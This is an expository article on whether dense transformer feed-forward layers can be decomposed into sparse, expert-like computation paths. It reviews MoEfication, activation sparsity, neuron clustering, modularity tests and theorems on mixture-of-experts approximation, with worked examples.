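# Whether dense neural network layers can be decomposed into sparse, expert-like computation paths

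## Dense layers, expert layers and what is being claimed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Most are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Dense layers, also called feed-forward or multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, then process each position separately, using all of their weights on every input. Many newer models use mixture-of-experts layers in place of dense layers. Each contains many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input.

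Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations a trained network performs. They would like to know whether a dense layer is in effect a mixture of experts, with a few specialised parts handling each input. If it is, they could study those parts in relative isolation. Otherwise, they have to make sense of thousands of interacting numbers at once. This involves several separate questions, which the formulas for the two kinds of layer help to distinguish.

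### A dense layer is a sum over neurons

Leaving out constant terms, a dense layer computes

y = D φ(E x)

Here x is the vector of numbers that represents one position in the text. The matrix E turns it into a longer hidden vector, the function φ acts on each hidden entry separately, and the matrix D maps the result back to the original length. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) study the smallest GPT-2 model, among others, in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. In that model, x has 768 entries and the hidden vector has 3,072.

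Each hidden entry is a neuron. Write eᵢ for the i-th row of E and dᵢ for the i-th column of D, and the same layer becomes

y = Σᵢ φ(eᵢ · x) dᵢ

The dot product eᵢ · x is large when x points along eᵢ, so eᵢ is the direction that neuron i reads. The neuron then adds a multiple of dᵢ to the output, so dᵢ is the direction it writes. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares the layer to a lookup in which the rows of E are keys, the vectors dᵢ are the stored values, and the layer adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match. The written direction never changes, because a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector (Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). Many recent models use a gated variant, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of x but still writes along a single direction.

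The number of neurons that contribute to a given input's output depends partly on the activation function φ. ReLU returns zero for every negative number, so a neuron with a negative reading adds nothing. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, GELU, which returns small non-zero values for negative readings instead. Almost every neuron therefore contributes something, so "inactive" has to mean that a neuron contributes less than some threshold.

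The layer adds its output y to a running vector, the residual stream, rather than replacing x with it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the original word embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every later layer takes its input from that sum. A dense layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream already contains the outputs of about 100 neurons for each of its dimensions.

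Because the residual stream is a sum, one can list exactly what each layer or neuron added to it. But later layers respond non-linearly to their input, so removing one contribution also changes what all the later layers add, as the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out. Finding a neuron's effect on the final output therefore requires intervening on the neuron and measuring how the output changes.

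### An expert layer is a sum with a gate

The mixture-of-experts idea goes back to the early 1990s. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, turned it into a component for large language models. Their layer computes

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Each Eᵢ(x) is the output of one expert, a small network with its own weights (unrelated to the matrix E above). The gate gᵢ(x) sets how much that expert counts on this input. A router computes the gates. It multiplies x by a trained matrix to get one score per expert and keeps the k highest scores. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each of those scores and divides by their total, to produce positive gates that sum to one. All other gates are exactly zero, so the computer can skip those experts. In the largest models that Shazeer and colleagues trained on a standard language benchmark, 4 of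 4,096 experts were active per input.

As a toy example, suppose a layer has two experts, E₁(x) = (x₁ + x₂, 0) and E₂(x) = (0, 2x₂), and the router's scores are the two entries of x. For x = (2, 1), the scores are 2 and 1, and the experts output (3, 0) and (0, 2).

- With k = 2, the softmax of the scores 2 and 1 gives gates of 0.73 and 0.27, so y = 0.73 · (3, 0) + 0.27 · (0, 2), or about (2.19, 0.54).
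- With k = 1, only the higher score survives. The gates are 1 and 0, y = (3, 0), and nobody needs to compute E₂.
- If the input changes to (1, 2), still with k = 1, the gates swap to 0 and 1, and y = (0, 4).

A dense layer's sum already has the form of an expert layer's sum, with gate gᵢ(x) = φ(eᵢ · x) and the constant vector dᵢ as the expert. Every dense layer can therefore be written as a mixture of experts, so claiming this about a particular layer is informative only when someone specifies the gate and the expert and shows that few gates are non-zero at a time. Researchers have proposed five kinds of unit, which define the gate and the expert differently.

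| Unit | Gate gᵢ(x) | Expert Eᵢ(x) | Where the unit comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron group | A router's output, zero for skipped groups | The group's share of the sum: φ(eⱼ · x) dⱼ added up over its neurons | The layer's own neurons, sorted into groups |
| Dictionary feature | The feature's activation, zero for all but a few | A fixed vector | A new, wider layer trained to imitate the old one |
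| Linear map | A router's output, zero for all but a few | A matrix applied to a hidden vector with no zeros forced on it | A new layer trained to imitate the old one |
| Weight component | An estimated importance between 0 and 1 | One simple piece of a weight matrix, applied to that matrix's input | Pieces fitted to sum to the original weights |
| Single neuron | φ(eᵢ · x) | The fixed vector dᵢ | The layer as it stands |

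Dictionary features and single neurons have constant experts, so only the gate depends on the input. An expert that is a linear map also transforms the input when its gate is open, so it can do much more computation. "Thirty active units" can therefore mean very different amounts of computation in different rows, and a fair comparison must count active parameters as well as active units.

The row for weight components fits the template less neatly than the others. The sum holds for each weight matrix separately, because φ is applied between the two matrices. The gate is also not part of the original computation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) train a second network to estimate how much each component matters on a given input. A value of 0 means this network predicts that removing the component would not change the model's output on that input.

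### Sparsity, superposition and polysemantic neurons

A description is sparse when few of its units are active on any one input. The usual measure is the active count, or L0, which is the number of units with non-zero weight, averaged over inputs. Every unit can still be active on some inputs. For example, an expert layer may use all 4,096 of its experts over a long text but only 4 at each position.

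Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an early image-recognition network responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that in large language models a neuron with one clean meaning seems to be the exception. If neurons were sparse and each stood for one recognisable thing, there would be little left to decompose.

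Their explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. They trained a very small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

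An example in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) shows why rarity helps. It places three colours in a plane, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), each 120 degrees from the others. If we store pure red and read each colour back by taking the dot product with its direction, the readings for red, green and blue are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The last two are false readings, which arise because red's direction overlaps with the other two, but they are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero and recovers red exactly. If we store red and green together, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and ReLU leaves the right two colours at half strength. If we store all three at full strength, the vectors cancel to (0, 0) and every reading is zero.

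Ivanitskiy and colleagues bound how many features can be active at once for this kind of read-out to work. With n features in d neurons, and directions that are suitably spread out, the read-out (plus a small negative offset) identifies the active features with high probability as long as their expected number is at most of the order of d/log n. To guarantee success for every possible combination, even with the best-spread directions they analyse, the number has to stay at the order of √d. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity. It also affects the choice of unit, because if a layer holds far more features than neurons, sorting its neurons into groups cannot separate the features, and the natural experts will outnumber the neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, very sparse ones, which would make the hidden mixture of experts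 more or less literal.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, though the two are often confused. If two features are represented across two neurons, but their directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though there is a dimension for each. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case along with others, such as features that no single direction represents. The evidence for superposition in trained networks is also disputed. Cammarata, in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the muddled neurons of that early image network to flaws in its architecture and weak tools for inspecting it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, add that whether a neuron is labeled "polysemantic" depends on what counts as a single concept. That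 seems right, and it means that a count of polysemantic neurons depends partly on the judgment of the person counting.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that a dense layer contains hidden experts may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that a sparse layer can replace the dense one, that the dense layer itself has separable parts, or that the parts identified are the ones the network uses in its computation.

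Approximation is a statement about outputs. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, gives it an exact form: an expert layer f_MoE approximates a dense layer f to within ε if

E over x ~ P of ‖f(x) − f_MoE(x)‖² ≤ ε

That is, the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over inputs x drawn from a distribution P, is at most ε. In practice, P is the distribution of vectors that reach the layer when the model processes ordinary text, and a good fit on these vectors does not guarantee a good fit on other inputs. The claim is also uninformative unless its author states both the error and the number of active parameters, since an expert layer that activates all its experts can match a dense layer of the same size perfectly. A second check is to replace the dense layer with the sparse one and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text.

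The modularity claim is that the original network has parts that do nothing on some inputs and can be removed on those inputs without harm. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as a precondition for decomposition, because a network that used all of its machinery equally on every input would have no separable parts to find. The test is ablation, which means removing a unit or scaling it down and observing the effect on the output. Testing a newly trained imitation does not show that the original is modular, however good the imitation's outputs are. Removing all the supposedly unused parts together is not enough either, because their effects can cancel. If one part adds 5 to a quantity and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shifts the result by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that removing any combination of the parts marked as unused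 leave the output intact.

The most demanding claim, about mechanism, is that the parts found are the steps by which the network gets from input to output. Modularity is not enough to establish this. If the entire model is described as one part, no ablation test can show that description to be wrong, because there is never an unused part to remove. A description that combines two unrelated mechanisms into one part also passes, as long as that part is kept whenever either mechanism is needed.

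Approximation doesn't settle it either. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points to sorting algorithms, which reach the same result by different routes. Here are two of them at work on the list 3 2 1:

- Insertion sort (put each number in its place among those before it): 3 2 1 → 2 3 1 → 1 2 3
- Selection sort (swap the smallest remaining number to the front): 3 2 1 → 1 2 3

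Both sorting methods return the right answer for every list, so comparing outputs can't show which one a machine is running. A table of memorised answers would also match them on the lists it contains, but it would fail on any other list. Similarly, an imitation that computes differently from the original may match it on all the text tested and differ on other text. Oldfield and colleagues count a close match in outputs as some evidence that a sparse layer is faithful to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues are stricter, calling a match necessary but not sufficient, and the sorting example supports their view.

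Olah notes a limit on how much the two computations can differ. Researchers usually replace a model one layer at a time and require each replacement to reproduce that layer's output. Two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the state of the list after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But the requirement only constrains each layer's output, so the computation inside the layer can still differ. For example, an output of (1, 1) could come from one expert that writes (1, 1), or from the sum of two experts that write (1, 0) and (0, 1).

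## Grouping a layer's own neurons into experts

The simplest candidates for hidden experts are groups of a layer's existing neurons. This requires no training of a new layer, so the groups are parts of the original network. In a layer that uses ReLU, neurons with negative values before the ReLU output exactly zero. Removing any combination of them leaves the layer's output on that input unchanged, and the neurons with positive values form a smaller layer that gives the same output. Individual ReLU neurons therefore automatically pass the strict ablation test from the previous section.

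Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, measured the share of neurons that each input activates in T5, a family of transformers that use ReLU. The average was between 1.5% and 5.6% in trained models, depending on the model and the task. An untrained network activates about half of its neurons, so the sparsity comes from training. Larger models were sparser, with the share on the pre-training task falling from 4.2% in the smallest T5 to 1.5% in the largest, which has 3 billion parameters. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Learn To be Efficient*, cite a similar figure for OPT, a ReLU model with 175 billion parameters, in which more than 95% of the activations are zero.

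Sparsity does not imply that the neurons fall into groups, though. Suppose a ReLU layer has two-dimensional inputs and four neurons, with weight vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and no biases. The input (2, 1) activates neurons 1 and 3, (−2, −1) activates 2 and 4, and (2, −1) activates 1 and 4. Every input with two non-zero entries activates half of the layer. If the two entries nearly always have the same sign, then {1, 3} and {2, 4} are good experts, and a router can almost always skip one of them. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, any split into two pairs needs both pairs on at least half of the inputs. The weights and the sparsity are the same in both cases, so whether the layer has good experts depends on the distribution of inputs.

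### How MoEfication builds its experts

MoEfication, the method that Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced, looks for such groups in three steps.

1. **Score every pair of neurons.** Writing hₙ(x) for the reading of neuron n on input x, the score is

   co-activation(n, m) = Σₓ hₙ(x) hₘ(x)

   where the sum runs over the inputs on which both readings are positive. If neuron n has readings 2, −1 and 1 on three inputs, and neuron m has 3, 4 and −2, only the first input counts and the pair scores 6.
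2. **Split the neurons into groups of 32.** The scores define a graph, with neurons as points and scores as the strengths of the links between them. A standard partitioning algorithm divides the graph into equal parts while cutting as little link strength as it can.
3. **Train a router.** A small two-layer network looks at x and predicts the total positive activation in each group. The layer then runs only the groups with the highest predictions.

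An alternative to the first two steps needs no data. It clusters the neurons by their input weights, using a version of k-means that keeps the clusters equal in size, on the assumption that neurons with similar input weights tend to fire on the same inputs.

Smaller groups require more computation for routing because there are more of them, while larger groups contain more inactive neurons whenever they run. T5-Large has 4,096 neurons per dense layer, which form 128 groups of 32. Running every group gives exactly the same output as the original layer, because the method only reorders the neurons.

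Zhang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models for particular tasks and found that running 10% to 30% of the feed-forward parameters kept over 95% of the original performance. The largest T5 kept nearly 98% on two of three tasks with only 10% of its neurons, whereas the smallest needed 30% to 40% for the same result.

### How much the grouping adds

These results are less informative about groups than they look, because a layer with so few active neurons can perform well even with crude grouping. On a sentiment task, the average input activates about 100 of the 4,096 neurons in a T5-Large layer. Those neurons could fit into four groups of 32. If they were scattered at random across the layer's 128 groups, each group would have a probability of 0.975³², or about 0.44, of containing none of them, so around 71 groups would contain at least one. In its main comparison, MoEfication ran 20% of the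 groups, or about 26, which is many more than the four that perfect grouping would require.

The most important comparison is with arbitrary groups. Zhang, Lin and colleagues included a "random" baseline that splits the layer into groups of 32 neurons in their original order. This is a reasonable substitute for a random split because a network's neurons start out interchangeable, so their order carries no information. The table gives accuracy for T5-Large with 20% of the neurons running. The tasks are sentiment (two answers), inference (deciding how one sentence relates to another, with three answers) and reading comprehension (four answers).

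| How the layer picks which groups to run | Groups | Sentiment | Inference | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs all of them | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| From the true activations | Arbitrary | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| From the true activations | Co-activation | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Learned router | Arbitrary | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Learned router | Co-activation | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| From one neuron per group | Arbitrary | 65.9 | 36.3 | 29.2 |
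| From one neuron per group | Co-activation | 85.3 | 68.5 | 54.7 |

With the learned router, co-activation groups beat arbitrary ones by 1.3, 3.4 and 4.0 points. Selecting groups by their true activations, which requires computing all the neurons first, reduces the advantage to between 0.4 and 1.8 points. With this selection, arbitrary groups score at most 2.2 points below the full layer. Most of MoEfication's headline result therefore comes from sparsity and would hold even with arbitrary groups.

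The last two rows are better evidence that the groups are real. They use a deliberately poor router, which scores each group by the reading direction of one neuron picked from it at random. Accuracy on the inference task is 68.5% with co-activation groups but falls to 36.3% with arbitrary groups, close to the 33% expected from guessing. One neuron evidently predicts a good deal about what the other 31 in its group will do when the groups are based on co-activation, and almost nothing when they are arbitrary.

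With the learned router, clustering neurons by reading direction scored 95.9, 87.5 and 78.7, about the same as grouping them by co-activation. So co-activation is largely visible in the weights. However, Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested only one arbitrary split and did not report how much results varied across repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

The groups were also used very unequally. When the smallest T5 ran 20% of its groups on the sentiment task, the router selected some groups for more than 80% of inputs and others for less than 10%. The same pattern appears in newer models.

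### Layers without exact zeros

Few current models use ReLU, so the exact case does not apply to most of them. BERT, an older model, uses GELU, so almost none of its activations are exactly zero. To apply MoEfication to it, Zhang, Lin and colleagues first replaced GELU with ReLU and trained the model for another 400 steps, compared with roughly 10,000 for the original training. Scores fell by 0.4 points on each of two tasks. In the altered BERT, over 80% of inputs activated less than 10% of the neurons, and 30% to 40% of the neurons were enough to recover 97% of the performance. Zheng and colleagues found that swapping in ReLU harms performance on some datasets.

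The most common choice today is a gated layer called SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) reports in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. It computes

y = D (SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where G and U are two input matrices, ⊙ multiplies the two resulting vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). SiLU, which acts on one of each neuron's two readings, brings strongly negative values close to zero without reaching it. A reading of −4 gives about −0.07, and if the neuron's other reading is 10, its activation is −0.7, which may be too large to ignore.

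Since no activation is exactly zero, researchers have to ask how many they can set to zero before the model gets noticeably worse. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) keep just enough of the largest activations for their magnitudes to add up to a chosen share p of the total. With activations of 6, 3 and 1 and p = 0.9, they keep the 6 and the 3. They lower p until the model retains only 99% of its original accuracy, and call the share of zeros at that point the critical sparsity. The table shows the critical sparsity of four models before instruction tuning and the number of neurons still active in each layer at that point.

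| Model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity | Neurons left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | about 3,400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 52% | about 6,900 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% | about 5,600 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 66% | about 9,500 |

Sparsity still tends to grow with model size, as it does in T5, and instruction tuning can raise it further, to 84% in the largest Gemma 3. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because a rule tuned to each layer might remove more. But a description that needs several thousand neurons per input is far from "a few experts", and T5's figure of 2% to 5% comes from an older kind of layer.

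Although one half of a SwiGLU neuron is called its gate, a small gate value is a poor guide to which neurons the model can do without. In Llama 3.1 8B, Szatkowski and colleagues could zero only 28% of the gate values, compared with 52% of the finished activations and 37% of the entries of x, which has not been through any gate. The critical sparsity also varied considerably between tasks, so a cut-off that works on one kind of text may remove too much on another.

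Developers can train a model to be sparser. Zheng and colleagues add a penalty that lowers the router's scores, then train the model to work with fewer groups. This cut LLaMA2-7B's response time by 25% while skipping about half of its neurons. The result shows that a network can learn to work with fewer active neurons, but it is weak evidence about whether the original network had groups.

### Converting current models into experts

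Recent conversion methods separate out the neurons that are active on nearly every token (the word pieces a model reads). Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*, recorded how often each neuron in Llama-2 7B was among the most strongly active in its layer. Most neurons were in this group on around 7% of tokens, but a minority were in it on nearly all of them. If a method spreads these neurons across all the experts, the router has to run nearly every expert on every input. Pei and colleagues therefore put them in a shared expert that always runs, and cluster the rest by when they fire. Their router scores each cluster by its most typical neuron, so it relies on the same predictability that let MoEfication's one-neuron router work.

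The shared expert seems to be a stable property of the model. When Pei and colleagues chose its neurons separately on mathematics, science and code, any two of the resulting sets overlapped by 80% to 86%.

Pei and colleagues' converted model predicts text about as well as the original when it skips few neurons, but it gets worse as it skips more. The original has a perplexity of 5.27, where lower is better. Perplexity is 5.25 with 12.5% of the neurons skipped, 5.78 with 25%, 7.71 with 50% and 12.73 with 75%. The slight improvement at 12.5% probably comes from fine-tuning, since they tuned the converted models on text from the same corpus they tested on. Without that tuning, a version that skips 25% has a perplexity of 7.32.

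*ExpertWeaver* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most telling comparison, for newer models, between skipping neurons individually and skipping them in groups. In Llama 3 8B, keeping only the half of the neurons with the largest gate values on each token lowered the average score on five benchmarks from 72.8 to 68.2. The researchers then grouped each layer's neurons into 64 experts, some shared and the others clustered by how neurons respond to different tasks. Skipping whole experts lowered the score to 60.4, even though only a quarter of the neurons were skipped. In Qwen2.5-7B, skipping half of the neurons individually lowered the score by 2.3 points, and skipping a quarter in groups lowered it by 8.2.

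Skipping half the neurons one by one thus does less damage than skipping a quarter of them in blocks. If the neurons that matter for an input were concentrated in a few groups, the two methods should perform much more similarly. But some of the loss may come from the router. The one-by-one method uses gate values that the layer has computed, whereas the experts' router estimates them from the average gate weights of each cluster. MoEfication's test with true activations would separate the two causes, but Zhao and colleagues do not report such a test.

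Neither paper reports these scores for arbitrary groups of the same size, so it is hard to say how much their clustering contributes. The closest comparison is from Pei and colleagues, whose experts score 44.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Two versions of MoEfication's weight-based clusters score 37.3% and 39.2% with the same router and the same light fine-tuning. But Pei and colleagues both use a shared expert and cluster neurons by activation, and either difference could explain the gain.

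A converted model can partly recover with further training. Zhao and colleagues trained a converted Qwen2.5-7B on another 200 billion tokens, after which it averaged 63.5 on eight benchmarks, against 72.5 for the original, while using a quarter of the dense-layer parameters. That much training changes the weights a great deal, so the score is better evidence about the conversion's value as a starting point than about experts in the original model.

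### Looking for modules

*MLPMoE* (2025) calls clusters of co-activating neurons "proto-experts". The term suggests that each cluster has a function, but co-activation alone does not establish this. A module usually means a group of units that work together, interact only weakly with the rest of the network and serve an identifiable function.

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether neurons that MoEfication groups together share functions. They assembled 576 yes-or-no problems: 529 about which sense of a word a sentence uses, 39 about whether a factual statement is true, and 8 based on standard language tasks. For each problem, they took each neuron's highest activation anywhere in the text and measured how well it separated the two answers. They counted the best 1% of neurons in a layer as specialised for that problem.

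They then divided each T5 layer into 16 groups and looked for groups with too many specialised neurons. Their null model deals the specialised neurons out at random, like cards, so that each group expects a sixteenth of them. A group counted as functional if its excess had a probability below 0.001 under this model. Here is the share of groups that passed:

| T5 model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
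|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

The middle row shows that the null model is unreliable. It predicts that about 0.1% of random groups will pass, but for word senses a quarter of them do. The calculation treats the problems as independent, but a neuron that is good at one is often good at others, so a group that happens to receive a few of these versatile neurons will look specialised. The random groups in the trained model are a much better baseline, and MoEfication's groups pass more often than these by 9 to 15 percentage points. This is real but modest evidence of functional grouping in T5, since at least two thirds of the groups do not pass for each of the three kinds of function.

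Zhang, Zeng and colleagues next tested whether the groups mattered. They divided each of the last four layers into 96 groups, ranked the groups by how well their neurons predicted the answers on four tasks, and added random noise to the activations of the top-ranked groups. Disturbing 10% of the groups in those layers, or about 3% of the groups in the whole model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to near chance. Once the disturbed share rose above 6%, this lowered accuracy more than adding noise to the same number of neurons chosen by their individual rank. They conclude that the neurons in a group cooperate.

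The experiment doesn't rule out that disturbing any set of neurons that fire together might be unusually harmful, whatever the set does, because the random control added noise only to scattered neurons and never to randomly chosen groups. Accuracy also fell on five tasks besides the four used for the ranking, whereas damage to a module would be expected to impair its own function and leave most others intact.

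The ranking of groups by how well they predict each function settled after about 15% of training, whereas the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. Averaging over many neurons would make any group look steadier, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because random groups settled more slowly than MoEfication's. The division into groups may therefore form early in training, before individual neurons settle into their roles.

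A different line of research ignores activations and looks for clusters in the weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph whose points are neurons, with links as strong as the absolute weights between them. For a division into clusters X₁, …, Xₖ, they calculate

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave cluster i, and vol(Xᵢ) adds up the strengths of all the links at each of its neurons. Suppose that neurons a and c are in one layer and b and d in the next, that a–b and c–d have strength 1, and that c–b has strength 0.1. The division {a, b}, {c, d} has an n-cut of 0.1/2.1 + 0.1/2.1, or about 0.1. The division {a, c}, {b, d} cuts every link and scores 2, the worst possible for two clusters.

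Any uneven set of weights produces some clustering, so Filan and colleagues compared each network with copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer. They trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers and then removed 90% of the weights. With ten clusters, networks trained on handwritten digits using dropout (randomly switching neurons off during training) had an average n-cut of 6.69, against 7.42 for their shuffled copies. All ten networks had lower n-cuts than all 320 of their shuffled copies. Six large networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection were also more clusterable than nearly all of their shuffled copies. Results for smaller convolutional networks were mixed, and common penalties on large weights had inconsistent effects.

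The effect is statistically clear but small. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of a cluster's link strength that leads outside it. This share is 67% for the digit networks, compared with 74% after shuffling, so their clusters hardly interact "weakly with the rest". An earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used "modular" for any network with a low n-cut. Filan and colleagues chose the narrower word "clusterability" and say only that their results give hope of modularity. They studied only image networks, and their graph does not carry over directly to transformers, where a neuron writes to the residual stream and can affect every later layer.

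In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) start from the function instead. They freeze a trained network and learn a mask that keeps only the individual weights needed for one sub-task. Comparing the masks for two sub-tasks shows which weights they share. They conclude that ordinary networks tend not to reuse the same weights when the same operation is needed in different places. Unlike co-activation or the n-cut, a mask ties weights to a function. But learning the mask is a form of training, so it may find weights that can perform the sub-task once the others are removed, even if the intact network does it another way.

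### Firing together and working together

Co-activation and shared function can come apart in both directions. Suppose a layer has to compute the absolute value of a number z. Two ReLU neurons are enough, one reading z and the other −z, with both writing along the same direction:

|z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z)

These two neurons compute |z| together, and removing either one gives the wrong answer for half of all values of z. Yet they never fire on the same input, so their co-activation score is exactly zero. They also read opposite directions, so the similarity of their weights gives no reason to group them. Separating them makes sense if the goal is to skip neurons efficiently, because each input needs only one of them, but understanding how the layer computes |z| requires looking at both.

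Conversely, two neurons may both fire whenever the text is in French, one helping with accents and the other with the spacing of punctuation. Grouping by co-activation would put them in the same expert, although they share only a trigger. To tell such a pair from a real module, researchers would have to disable the group and check that a particular ability suffers while others survive, then repeat the test with equally active control groups. The noise experiment on T5 neither checked for this selective loss nor used such controls.

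If superposition is common, it also limits how well neurons can be grouped, and better clustering cannot remove this limit. A neuron that helps represent several features does so with different neurons for each feature, but it can belong to only one group.

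## When a mixture of experts can approximate a dense layer

A newly trained expert layer avoids this limit because its experts need not consist of the original neurons. Boix-Adsera hypothesises that such layers can closely approximate every dense layer in a trained transformer while using far fewer active parameters. This differs from the familiar observation that models built with expert layers work well, because those models learn their experts from the start, whereas here the experts have to copy a dense layer that is already trained.

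Boix-Adsera presents two theorems and an experiment. Both theorems concern the simplest possible target, a layer that returns its input unchanged. Together they show that sparse experts can easily copy this layer on one kind of input but cannot copy it on another.

### Gaussian inputs defeat sparse experts

In the first theorem, the d entries of x are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, so the squared length of x averages 1. The target is the identity, f(x) = x. The mixture has m experts and runs at most k of them, and its gate is "hard", meaning that all active experts get equal weight. Let n be the number of neurons that run on one input, which is k times the number of neurons per expert. Then there are positive constants c and c′, the same for every d, such that no mixture with

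n < d/2 and mᵏ ≤ e^(cd)

can bring the average squared error down to c′. Because the squared length of x averages 1, c′ is a share of the total variance, and it does not shrink as d grows.

The proof uses the fact that the gate divides the inputs into regions, one for each combination of experts. Within a region, the same experts always run, so the mixture acts as a dense layer with n neurons. Its output then depends on x only through n directions, which leaves more than half of the dimensions of x unused. With Gaussian inputs, the unused dimensions are independent of the ones the experts use, so they cannot be predicted from them.

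The mixture could still learn something about the unread dimensions from the region itself. For example, a router could choose experts according to the signs of the unread entries, and knowing the sign of a Gaussian entry removes about 64% of its variance. But each extra sign doubles the number of regions, so the signs of 256 entries take 2²⁵⁶ regions, or about 10⁷⁷. In general, the more a region reveals about x, the less probable it is. A lemma from *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025), an earlier paper by Boix-Adsera and Philippe Rigollet, makes this trade-off exact. It leads to the bound

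error ≥ (a/d) · (d − C k log m − n)

where a and C are further constants. The term n counts the dimensions that the neurons read, and C k log m limits how many more the choice of experts can reveal. Under the theorem's two conditions, these terms together stay well below d, so a fixed share of the variance remains out of reach.

### Sparse inputs make experts sufficient

The second theorem replaces the Gaussian inputs with inputs that have a hidden sparse structure. It has two main conditions:

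- Every input has length at most 1 and is a combination of k vectors from a dictionary v₁, …, vₘ.
- The dictionary vectors are nearly perpendicular. If we pick any k of them, project a vector onto each one separately and add up the results, the sum differs from the projection onto their joint span by at most a fraction γ of that projection's length.

Then for every matrix A, there is a hard-gated mixture of one-neuron experts, with k active, that approximates Ax with error at most γ‖A‖. Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector.

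The proof constructs the mixture. After scaling every vᵢ to length 1, it assigns one expert to each:

Eᵢ(x) = k (vᵢ · x) A vᵢ

Each expert is a single linear neuron that reads the input along vᵢ and writes along A vᵢ. The gate opens the k experts whose vectors make up x and gives each a weight of 1/k, which cancels the factor k. The output is A applied to the sum of (vᵢ · x) vᵢ over the active experts. If the vectors are exactly perpendicular, that sum is x and the output is exactly Ax. Otherwise the sum is off by at most γ, and applying A multiplies the error by at most ‖A‖.

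Boix-Adsera's example uses the standard basis. Every input has a single entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the target is again the identity. With d = 3 and x = (0, 1, 0), the router scores each expert by the matching entry of x and selects expert 2, which reads 1 and writes (0, 1, 0). One active neuron is enough for any d. A dense layer needs at least d neurons, because its outputs must span d dimensions and each neuron writes along only one.

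That factor of d depends on what counts as active. Suppose the dense layer uses ReLU and its neuron i takes only entry i as input. On the input (0, 1, 0), only neuron 2 gives a non-zero output, so the dense layer is just as sparse as the mixture. The mixture's router also has to process all d entries to find the 1, and the count of active neurons doesn't include that computation.

The theorem does not establish how a router would find the right experts. Boix-Adsera points to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a vector from a few dictionary entries. They identify the active entries with one matrix multiplication and a top-k selection, the same operations a standard router uses to choose experts.

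The error bound is also looser than it looks. Boix-Adsera expects γ to be of order 1/√d, the typical size of the dot product between two random directions in d dimensions. But the overlaps add up as more vectors become active, and for k random directions γ is roughly 2√(k/d) or a little more. With 32 active vectors in 512 dimensions, γ exceeds 0.5, so the bound guarantees very little. A trained mixture may do much better than this construction, so experiments are needed to determine whether mixtures can approximate real layers well.

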